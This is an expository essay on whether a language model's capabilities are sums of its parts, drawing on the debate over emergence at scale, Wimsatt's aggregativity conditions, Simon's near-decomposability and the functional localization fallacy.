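# Tests for whether an AI model's capability is the sum of its parts

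## Capabilities, the parts of a model, and three meanings of emergence

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Such models can also do arithmetic, translate and write computer programs, and researchers disagree about how these abilities relate to the network's internal parts. A model's ability to add two numbers, for example, might depend on a few identifiable parts. It might be spread over the whole network, with every part contributing a little. Or it might come from how particular parts are arranged, much as a clock keeps time because of how its gears mesh. This matters in practice because a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability or correct a single fault needs to know what to change and what else will change with it.

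Philosophers of science call a property of a whole *aggregative* when it does not depend on how the parts are organized, and *emergent*, in one precise sense, when it does. The weight of a set of stones is aggregative because it stays the same however one stacks them. The ability to span a gap is emergent because the stones have it when they form an arch but not when they form a heap. In writing about AI, however, "emergent" usually means something else, and switching between the meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

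### What a capability is

A capability is what a model can reliably do on a kind of task, as measured by a stated test. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin defend a more exact definition, that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and "tried" doesn't imply that the model has a mind. A model "tries" to add when addition is the best explanation of its output. To check this from the model's behaviour, they propose testing whether the output changes when the problem changes and stays the same when only the wording does.

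Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. The model may have added the numbers, or it may have followed an earlier instruction to output 57 whatever the question. In the second case, it would still answer 57 if the user replaced 23 with 24. A correct answer by itself is therefore weak evidence that the model can add. Similarly, when a model has memorized the answers to a test, its success does not carry over to questions it has not seen.

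The choice of test matters just as much, because someone has to decide which questions count as instances of the task and what counts as success. For tasks less clearly defined than addition, there are many ways to decide. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to defeat them. Anyone who had searched BERT for the parts responsible for logical inference would have found the parts that detect overlapping words instead.

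In psychology, a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Several recent authors want AI evaluation to adopt this idea. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) requires a theory of the ability being tested and test items that sample the attributes the theory links to that ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends a 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which trust in a test rests on the lawful relations between its scores and other measurements.

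It also matters where the model ends, because results vary with the prompt and with the procedure for picking each word from the model's predictions. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt and the procedure as background conditions. They identify the model with its core function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. On this view, if a filter blocked every harmful answer, the product would lose an ability that the model inside it kept. Failure under one prompt also does not show that the model lacks an ability.

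### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back, so later layers receive the original vector plus the results of all earlier layers.

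A typical layer contains two kinds of part. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head working at one token gives a weight to each earlier token, and to the current one, and brings over a mixture of what it finds there according to those weights. The weights make up the head's attention pattern. The rest of the layer, a block known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. It consists of many *neurons*, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. After the last layer the model converts the stream into scores for the next token. Leaving aside some constant terms, then:

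final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all neurons

Each term in this sum depends on earlier terms. A head in the tenth layer reads what heads in the third layer wrote, and without those heads it would add something different. The outputs add up by construction, but it takes experiments to find out whether the parts' contributions to a capability also add up.

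Researchers mainly use two kinds of experiment to study what a component contributes. In *ablation*, the researcher switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures the change in the model's performance. In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy a single attention head's output from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that head carried some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. A single ablation or patch changes one thing in an otherwise intact network, so it doesn't show how several changes would combine.

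### Emergence as a sudden jump with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the most common meaning of emergence in AI research. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. The standard example is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got less than 1% of sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. This jump was striking because general prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as models grow.

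Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump comes from the scoring. Suppose the probability p that a model gets any one token right rises gradually with model size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, accuracy is roughly p to the power L. For a long answer, accuracy stays near zero through most of p's rise and then increases sharply. Token edit distance, which counts the wrong tokens, is about L × (1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

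Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump appeared when they measured accuracy and vanished when they measured token edit distance on the same outputs. More test questions showed that even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. They concede that errors are not really independent, but the formula still explains much of the pattern. If a three-digit sum is treated as three independent digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit success rates of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which climb fairly steadily with each doubling in model size.

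There are good objections. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that prediction error on such tasks improves while accuracy is still flat, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with multiple-choice tasks by switching to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities (lower is better). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without any gain in the ability to tell right options from wrong ones. Take a test with four options, each correct equally often, and two models whose answers don't depend on the question. A model that always puts full confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75.

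Token edit distance has a similar weakness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, which is only one edit from the correct answer but off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task the measure barely separates hard questions from easy ones. This is the problem of construct validity again, since a measure may be smoother because it tracks something other than the capability.

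Published curves usually show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which fix such things as the starting values, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Around the critical size, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As models grew, the most common result jumped, while the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually.

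They found the same split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. They reset its final attention layer and output layer, then continued its training in 80 separate runs on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. In some runs, the model ended near 0% accuracy and could not answer in the right format. In the others, it ended at or above 25%, the rate for guessing. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation, at least for these tasks. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) still describes apparent emergence as largely disappearing under smooth metrics.

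### Emergence as a compressed description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that in physics and biology, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description of it is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, one can describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts its flow from a few bulk quantities, without reference to the molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change, so the shape of the curve doesn't matter.

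They list five conditions and hold that "emergence" typically applies when at least some are met. *Scaling* means that adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organization that allows a simpler description. *Criticality* means that the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new state allows a new description. *Compression* means that the system itself uses compressed representations. *Novel bases* means that it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities. *Generalization* means that it can use what it acquired on one task for different ones.

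It is hard to judge from outside whether a language model meets these conditions, and Krakauer and colleagues explain why by contrasting two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple components following simple rules produce complex structure, as when atoms form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, systems such as brains, economies and language models take their structure from a complex environment. Since training adjusts every parameter of a model individually, an impressive result may just reflect how much was put into the model. They give the example of a program whose performance leaps when its last piece is added, but in their view the leap does not make the ability emergent. To show emergence, researchers would have to find the compressed description inside the network and show that the network uses it.

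The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal model of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even here, because a later study described that internal model as a large bag of heuristics and because they find only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard in their survey and note that most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it.

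Having a short description is different from depending on how the parts are organized. Total mass, for example, is one of the quantities in fluid dynamics, and it is just a sum over the parts. A mechanism can also depend on the exact connections among thousands of parts and have no short description. Krakauer and colleagues quote a similar finding by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that only an enormous causal graph could faithfully describe what their model did, even in relatively simple cases.

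### Emergence as dependence on organization

In the remaining sense, the one philosophers use, a capability is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organized. Applying this definition requires a *composition function*, the rule that gives the property of the whole from the properties of the parts. We can then ask whether the result depends on how the parts are arranged. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, broke this question into four conditions, but a simple case is enough to show how different it is from the question of sudden jumps.

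Suppose a task has ten steps and succeeds only if every step does. If a model performs each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds at the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate on each step (p) | Success on the whole task | Average number of failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

On a graph of whole-task success against model size, this would look like an ability that arrives from nowhere. Yet the composition function is a plain product. If the steps have different success rates, one can swap the third with the seventh, or multiply the first five together and then the last five, and the result is the same. The rise is abrupt and organization plays no part in it. (A product is not literally a sum, since improving one step is worth more when the others already work. Taking logarithms turns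 it into one, so whether the steps "interact" depends on the scale of measurement.)

The parts in this example are sub-skills, not physical components. The arithmetic would be the same whether one attention head served all ten steps or a single step needed hundreds of neurons. A capability could therefore be a simple product of its sub-skills even if each sub-skill depended on a complicated arrangement of heads and neurons.

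The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose the task is to name the country where a person was born by first recalling the town and then recalling which country the town is in. The second step uses the result of the first, so the steps don't work in reverse order. If successively larger models answer 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90% of such questions, the curve is a straight line, even though the ability depends on the order of the steps at every model size.

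One popular reading of the metric dispute is therefore wrong. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported the work of Schaeffer and colleagues as showing that language models are "not greater than the sum of their parts". The experiments compared models of different sizes under different scoring rules and did not examine the parts of any model. Even if every curve were smooth, the curves would not be evidence about how a model's parts are organized.

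Jumps and organization may occur together. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at many points during training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions. Using a form of activation patching, they took the attention patterns of individual heads from the version just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it. Patching the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference, and patching fewer heads recovered less. On the repetition task, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that finds what to copy.

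Needing both parts does not prove that a capability depends on how they are organized. The ten-step task needs all ten of its steps, but its composition function ignores their order. Depth is a better clue. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, models with a single layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however many heads that layer had, whereas some models with more layers did. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only with a minimum number of layers. Extra heads seem to help on such tasks only if some come after others, which is what one would expect if later heads use the output of earlier ones. However, these comparisons are between separately trained models, which differ in more than their arrangement. A direct test would keep the parts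 of one trained model as they are and change only their order or connections.

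## Wimsatt's four conditions for a property that is the sum of its parts

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt devised several tests for whether a whole is no more than the sum of its parts. One is to change only the order or connections of a system's parts. The tests began as handouts for courses he taught in Chicago in 1971 with the population biologist Richard Levins, and he published them in 1986. *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) presents them as a way of finding emergence, and *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) applies them to amplifiers, genes and the fitness of animals.

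Parts can be organized in too many ways to list, so Wimsatt first asks what a property would be like if their organization made no difference to it. He then sorts emergent properties by how they differ from that case.

### The four conditions

For a system S with parts s₁ to sₘ, the composition function has this form:

P(S) = F(properties of s₁, properties of s₂, …, properties of sₘ)

Here P is the property of the whole and F is the rule that yields it. For the weight of a heap of stones, F adds up the weights of the stones. Relative to a given way of dividing the system, P is aggregative if it meets four conditions:

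- *Rearrangement*: P stays the same when one changes the order of the parts or swaps some of them for equivalent parts.
- *Size*: when one adds or removes parts, P changes in amount at most, and not in kind.
- *Regrouping*: P stays the same when one takes the system apart and puts it together again in different groups.
- *No interaction*: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing P.

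Rearrangement corresponds to the arithmetic rule that a + b = b + a, and regrouping corresponds to the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). The size condition means roughly that one can work out the value for five parts from the value for four parts and the new part.

Mass meets all four conditions however one divides the object. So do energy, momentum and electric charge, and Wimsatt thinks this is why physics has conservation laws for them. Strictly, physicists now treat mass and energy as one conserved quantity. Volume does not meet all four conditions. A bucket of sand mixed with a bucket of gravel fills less than two buckets, because the sand settles into the gaps in the gravel.

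Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, violates the condition of no interaction. Its four subunits together take up and release oxygen more efficiently than four separate units would. For comparison, Wimsatt suggests the lamprey, a jawless fish whose haemoglobin works as single units.

Testing the size condition requires adding parts to a particular model or removing them. Wei and colleagues catalogued sudden jumps that appear as language models get larger, but these don't test the condition, because developers train the larger model separately instead of adding parts to the smaller one.

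The conditions also overlap. Wimsatt sees close connections between rearrangement and regrouping, and between size and the absence of interaction. He first describes the four as separately necessary and jointly sufficient, but concedes in a note that they may not be fully independent and that he would welcome sensible additions. The overlap does little harm if one uses the conditions as tests, because a redundant test adds work without changing the result. But two failures may have a single cause, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how organized a system is.

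Kistler notes in *The Material Mind* that a quartz crystal stays transparent when one swaps its molecules or removes a few, yet its transparency seems emergent, since no single molecule is transparent. Meeting one or two of the conditions is therefore not enough to make a property the sum of its parts, which Wimsatt would accept. The swap is also a weak test, because exchanging a molecule for an identical one hardly counts as a rearrangement, whereas crushing the crystal turns the same molecules into a white powder. Wimsatt similarly allows that a pile of rocks stays stable after a swap if the rocks are exactly alike.

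Kistler also points out that the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity, although the mass of the heap is still aggregative. Wimsatt's wording already allows for this, because it rules out only interactions that affect the property in question.

### A chain of amplifiers

Wimsatt's main example is a chain of amplifiers, each of which multiplies the strength of a signal and passes it on. Suppose there are four, with amplification ratios of 2, 3, 5 and 10. The ratio for the whole chain is 2 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 300. Reordering the amplifiers leaves the total at 300, and so does treating them as two larger amplifiers with ratios of 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 × 10 = 50. Adding a fifth amplifier with a ratio of 2 changes only the amount of amplification, from 300 to 600.

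It is less obvious that the amplifiers don't interact. The amplifier with a ratio of 2 adds 150 to the total when the other three are present, but would add only 1 alone. Wimsatt counts the condition as met because the exponent is what matters here. Engineers measure amplification in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which these four ratios are about 6, 9.5, 14 and 20, which add up to 49.5. "Aggregative" therefore doesn't literally mean additive. The ten-step task in the previous section passes for the same reason. Wimsatt leaves the choice of scale to the theory and the purpose at hand.

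In all these variations, the amplifiers stay in a single line, which is itself a form of organization. This is easy to overlook because people normally connect amplifiers this way. Suppose the engineer instead builds two branches, one with the ratios 2 and 3 and the other with 5 and 10, sends the same signal into both and adds their outputs. The total is 6 + 50 = 56. Swapping the 2 with the 3, or exchanging the two whole branches, leaves the total unchanged, but swapping the 3 with the 10 changes it to 20 + 15 = 35. The same four amplifiers give 300, 56 or 35, depending on how she connects them.

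Even in a single line, the order of the amplifiers can matter, because real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose one amplifier doubles its input, up to a maximum output of 4 volts, and another multiplies its input by 10, up to 30 volts. If a 1-volt signal goes through the doubling amplifier first, it becomes 2 volts and then 20. In the opposite order, it becomes 10 volts and then only 4, the doubling amplifier's limit. A 0.1-volt signal becomes 2 volts in either order, so someone who tested the chain only with weak signals would wrongly conclude that order never matters.

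### The choice of parts and the choice of tolerance

The chain is aggregative when its parts are whole amplifiers, but not when they are smaller pieces. Inside each amplifier, the order of the components matters a great deal, which is why people need circuit diagrams to build one. Cutting a resistor at random also doesn't give two pieces that work like the original.

Genetics provides a less artificial case. A gamete (a sperm or egg cell) carries one chromosome from each of the parent's pairs, and geneticists want to predict how common each type of gamete will be. Suppose two genes are on the same chromosome, one with variants A and a, the other with B and b. In one population, half the chromosomes carry A with B and the other half carry a with b. In a second population, all four combinations are equally common. Each variant has a frequency of 50% in both populations, so multiplying the frequencies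 of A and B predicts 25% AB gametes in both. If we ignore the exchange of segments between chromosomes, the prediction is right for the second population, but in the first the true figure is 50%. The prediction fails there because genes on the same chromosome are inherited together, and the separate frequencies don't show which variants share a chromosome.

Counting whole chromosomes instead of genes removes this error, and in Wimsatt's table the property then passes on rearrangement. It still fails on size and regrouping, since adding or removing pieces of a genome usually does serious harm. Some of his other cases are equally mixed:

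| Property | Rearrangement | Size | Regrouping | No interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume | In some cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stability of a pile of rocks | Only if the rocks are identical | No | No | No |
| Frequency of a gamete type, with genes as parts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frequency of a gamete type, with chromosomes as parts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
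| Amplification by ideal amplifiers in a line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amplification by real amplifiers in a line | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

A property is aggregative without qualification only if it meets all four conditions under every physically possible decomposition, which Wimsatt calls an almost impossibly strong demand. Usually one can say only that a property meets certain conditions for certain parts. Likewise, whether a language model's capability is the sum of its parts depends on whether the parts are taken to be attention heads, neurons or something else.

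Since so little passes, nearly every property counts as emergent. Huneman (2006), in *Emergence made ontological*, objects that defining emergence by wholes and parts risks making it trivial, because it takes in so many ordinary properties. He prefers to call a process emergent when its simulation is incompressible, meaning that there is no shortcut to the outcome. (This is nearly the reverse of the definition that Krakauer and colleagues give.)

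Wimsatt accepts that his notion is very weak. He replies that it matches how most scientists he knows use the word, and that anyone who prefers a stronger notion will still need this one for cases such as the oscillator discussed below. *Reductionism and its heuristics* (Wimsatt, 2006) gives a better defence. Aggregativity has "near-zero extension", meaning that almost nothing is fully aggregative, but properties fall short of it in different ways that are worth recording. The oxygen uptake of haemoglobin and the output of the branched amplifiers are both emergent, but the first depends on cooperation among subunits and the second on which amplifiers share a branch. If Wimsatt is right, we would learn almost nothing from finding only that a language model's capability is emergent, and researchers would do better to report which changes leave the capability intact.

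A condition can also be met approximately. For any property with a numerical value, one can set a tolerance, ±ε, and count a condition as met if the value changes by no more than that. The two real amplifiers above give the same result in either order for signals up to 0.2 volts. With a tolerance of 20%, the limit rises to 0.25 volts. Wimsatt had used tolerances in the same way in 1974 to describe how nearly a system divides into separate modules, a question he took up from the economist Herbert Simon.

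A property may meet the conditions within a narrow range but fail them badly outside it, just as a curve can look straight over a short enough stretch. Models of inheritance often treat a trait as the sum of small contributions from many genes, and this can work well as long as everything else in the organism stays normal. But the genes that affect eye colour can add up only in an animal that has eyes, and growing eyes takes many other genes. For the same reason, evidence that small changes to a network add up would not show that large ones do.

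### Why the form of an equation does not settle the matter

Inspecting the composition function cannot replace the experiments, even when the function is a sum or a product and order and grouping therefore seem not to matter. Wimsatt shows this by comparing two formulas that Levins proposed in 1968 for the fitness of an organism that passes through several environments. In both, W₁, W₂ and so on are the organism's fitnesses in each environment alone, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the proportions of time it spends in them.

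Fine-grained environment: W = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …

Coarse-grained environment: W = W₁^p₁ × W₂^p₂ × …

The first formula applies when environments alternate so quickly that the organism experiences only their average. The second applies when each environment lasts a long time and the organism has to live through all of them. If an organism spends half its time in each of two environments, and its fitness is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.3.

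Fitness depends on the order of the environments, even though neither formula includes order and each therefore seems to describe an aggregative property. Reordering the environments so that all the short periods of each kind form one long period turns the fine-grained case into the coarse-grained one. If order made no difference, fitness would have to be both 0.5 and 0.3.

Wimsatt illustrates this with imaginary checkerboards where the air is at 0°C above the squares of one colour and 50°C above the others, giving a comfortable average of 25°C. A water buffalo about 3 metres long can cross squares 10 metres wide without harm because its body warms and cools slowly. A fruit fly on the same board would die or suffer badly before it crossed a single square. The fly would be fine on squares 10 millimetres wide, and the buffalo would be in danger on squares 10 kilometres wide. Each of Levins's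 formulas is a fair approximation at one extreme, but to derive them he had to assume that earlier environments don't affect how an organism fares in later ones. That assumption removed the effects of order before he reached the final equations.

One therefore has to know how someone arrived at an equation before drawing conclusions from its form. The sum for a transformer's final stream is another example, since its form does not show that the later terms depend on the earlier ones.

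Additive behaviour can also result from elaborate organization. A machine that can only do sums behaves perfectly additively, but nobody would expect it to work if its circuits were rearranged at random. Wimsatt's biological example is meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs (gametes). Complicated cellular machinery sorts the chromosomes so reliably that the frequencies of gametes look almost like simple products. So if two of a model's capabilities combined additively, the network might still rely on an intricate arrangement to keep them separate.

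### Emergent properties that science can explain

Philosophers have often called a property "emergent" when science cannot explain it from the parts. As Kistler recounts, the philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine without studying samples of the compound. Quantum mechanics soon let scientists derive some basic chemical properties from the physics of atoms. As Kistler reads Broad's definition, a property may stop being emergent as soon as scientists develop a better theory.

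Wimsatt's definition does not have this consequence, as his example of an electronic oscillator shows. To build one, an engineer connects a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed loop with a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates by itself, and they have to be connected in the right way, so oscillation is emergent. Yet it isn't mysterious. If the resistance is small, the frequency is approximately

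f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. With a coil of 1 millihenry and a capacitor of 1 microfarad, the circuit oscillates about 5,000 times a second. The explanation uses only the parts and their connections, and it is complete. Wimsatt even expects sciences to find more emergence as they advance, because more detailed models include more of the interactions.

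On Wimsatt's account, an AI model's capability can be emergent even if researchers can explain it. A full explanation of how certain attention heads work together to produce an answer would be evidence that the capability depends on how the model's parts are organized, but it would not show that the capability had never been emergent.

How easily one can reach such an account depends on the kind of system. Wimsatt builds on Levins's 1970 distinction between three kinds. In an *aggregate* system, the property of interest is a statistic of the parts, such as their average. The parts may affect one another physically, but this doesn't affect the question being asked. In a *composed* system, such as an electrical circuit, the connections matter, but an engineer can still learn all she needs about each part by studying it alone. In an *evolved* system, the parts developed together, and it may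 be unclear even what the parts are.

The oscillator is a composed system, and much of the optimism about taking complicated things apart comes from systems like it. For evolved systems, Wimsatt recommends using several decompositions side by side, since each may capture interactions that the others split between parts. A trained language model has features of both composed and evolved systems. Engineers designed its layers and attention heads and know exactly how they connect. But training adjusted the weights in all of them together, so what a head does may make sense only in relation to the others, and the parts that the engineers designed may not match how the trained model divides its work.

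### The functional localization fallacy

Researchers have good reason to look for parts whose contributions simply combine, because such parts allow much simpler theories. Suppose a geneticist wants to follow ten genes, each with two variants. If she has to track every type of gamete, she needs 1,023 independent frequencies, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types and their frequencies sum to 1. If she can treat the genes separately, she needs only ten. It is sensible to treat genes separately wherever that works, and natural to start thinking of them as the real units.

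The next step, which Wimsatt calls a *functional localization fallacy*, is to conclude that because a decomposition is especially revealing, the parts it yields are all that matter. A narrower form of the fallacy, which he discusses with reference to the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, is to credit a function of the whole system to one important part.

The chain of amplifiers shows how easily someone can make the narrower mistake. If the engineer replaces the amplifier with a ratio of 10 by a plain wire, the total falls from 300 to 30, a loss of 90%. She might conclude that this amplifier contributes 90% of the amplification. But replacing the amplifiers with ratios of 5, 3 and 2, one at a time, gives losses of 80%, 67% and 50%, and the four losses add up to 287%. Each experiment correctly measures the effect of removing one amplifier, but the results are not shares of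 a total, even though the chain passes all four of Wimsatt's tests.

Wimsatt's most prominent example of the broader mistake is the "selfish gene". In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how a gene can spread by causing its carriers to help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Wimsatt regards this as a powerful insight that others exaggerated into the doctrine that selection is only about genes. Defenders of the gene's-eye view would dispute that description. The earlier history of genetics is a less contentious example of how real success can encourage the fallacy.

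Around 1900, biologists expected a theory of heredity to explain both how parents pass on traits and how those traits develop in the offspring. Thomas Hunt Morgan complained in 1909 that Mendel's theory did not explain development. Within a few years, his own group was explaining patterns of inheritance in fruit flies by the positions of genes on chromosomes, with great success, but leaving development out. Critics kept raising the omission until 1922, when Hermann Muller pointed out that mutations with very different effects on the organism were all equally heritable. Geneticists could therefore study transmission by itself. But they had solved only part of the original problem, and by Wimsatt's account, biologists did not put the two parts back together until evolutionary developmental biology arose towards the end of the twentieth century.

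## Decomposition, localization and near-decomposability

Scientists who take complicated systems apart often rely on separations like the one between heredity and development, but Wimsatt's conditions don't test for them. Besides asking whether the arrangement of the parts matters, researchers can ask whether a system divides into parts they can study separately, and whether particular parts are responsible for particular functions. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson use *decomposition* for the attempt to separate a system's functions or structures, and *localization* for the assignment of functions to structures.

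### Strong interactions inside groups, weak ones between them

In 1962 Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak but not negligible ones between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick inner walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the whole building it takes days.

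The smallest version of this has two rooms, A and B, with two equal cubicles in each. The matrix below shows how fast, in degrees per hour, the row's cubicle warms for each degree that the column's cubicle is warmer than it.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The temperature of cubicle A1, for instance, changes at this rate:

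1 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1)

All the large numbers lie in two blocks, one for each room. If the cubicles start at 30, 18, 10 and 22°C, the four equations give these temperatures:

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 hours | 23.8 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1 day | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 days | 20.6 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 10 days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

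In the short run, one can study each room by itself. If we ignore room B, we would expect both cubicles in room A to settle at their average of 24°C, and after three hours we would be wrong by only 0.2 degrees. Over several days we would be badly wrong, because room A cools to 20°C. But by then one thermometer in each room is enough to predict the later temperatures. The gap between the two room averages shrinks by about 2% an hour, so it halves roughly every 35 hours, whatever the differences inside the rooms. If room B's cubicles had started at 0 and 32°C instead of 10 and 22°C, the room's average would have been the same, and so would every later figure for room A in the table.

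Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, show that, in general, one can approximate a nearly decomposable system with a set of independent subsystems, one for each group, and an aggregate system with one variable per group. The approximation improves as the numbers outside the blocks approach zero. If the wall between the rooms let through as much heat as the partitions, the temperature difference between the rooms would halve about every 21 minutes, and neither room would ever behave as if it were alone.

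Near-decomposability describes how the parts of a system interact, whereas aggregativity describes a single property of the system, and the same building can have both aggregative and non-aggregative properties. Its final temperature is aggregative because it is the average of the four starting temperatures, regardless of which cubicle starts at which temperature. Suppose someone swaps the air in A2 and B1, so that room A starts at 30 and 10°C and room B at 18 and 22°C. The building still ends up at 20°C. The time it takes to get there is not aggregative, because it depends on the arrangement. After the swap, each room averages 20°C from the start, so every cubicle comes within 0.1 degrees of that temperature in under two and a half hours, instead of nearly eight days.

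Simon expected nearly decomposable systems to be common in nature and argued for this with a parable about two watchmakers, retold in Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*. Each watch has about 1,000 parts, and something interrupts the work about once every 100 steps. Tempus has to fit all the parts together before his watch is stable, so he succeeds only about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, finishing a unit 90% of the time, and then combines them. By analogy, evolution should produce complex organisms much faster if it can build them from stable units.

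Bechtel objects that evolution seldom works like Hora. More often it duplicates an existing part, and the copies then specialize while remaining connected to everything else. Even the mitochondria in animal cells, which probably descend from free-living bacteria, have passed some of their DNA to the cell's nucleus and now depend on proteins that the cell makes. The parable fits a language model even less well, since training adjusts all the weights together and never assembles finished units. A trained network may still be nearly decomposable, but only measurement could show this.

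Simon also thought that people might fail to notice or understand complex systems that lacked this kind of structure. If he was right, the many nearly decomposable systems in the scientific literature are weaker evidence than they seem, because scientists would have had more success with those systems than with others.

### Matching functions to parts

A researcher can decompose a system from the bottom up, by identifying its physical parts, or from the top down, by dividing its task into subtasks. A localization is a hypothesis that a certain part carries out a certain subtask. According to Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, Bechtel and Richardson regard this procedure as a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that saves much work but fails systematically when its assumptions are false. The main assumption is that the system is nearly decomposable.

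The simplest hypothesis is a *direct localization*, which assigns a whole capacity to one part. In 1881, for example, Hermann Munk assigned basic visual processing to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, because damage there impaired sight. Such a claim can be correct and still explain little because, as Ylikoski points out, it identifies what produces the effect but not how, and we still have to ask how the part itself works.

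David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1960s that the cells in Munk's region seemed to detect only edges. Researchers then looked further forward in the brain and found areas that responded to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects. This is a *complex localization*, in which researchers divide the capacity into subtasks and look for the part that performs each one. Ylikoski thinks a failed direct localization can teach researchers more than a successful one. Researchers can usually work out why a simple hypothesis failed, and the reason shows something about how the system is organized.

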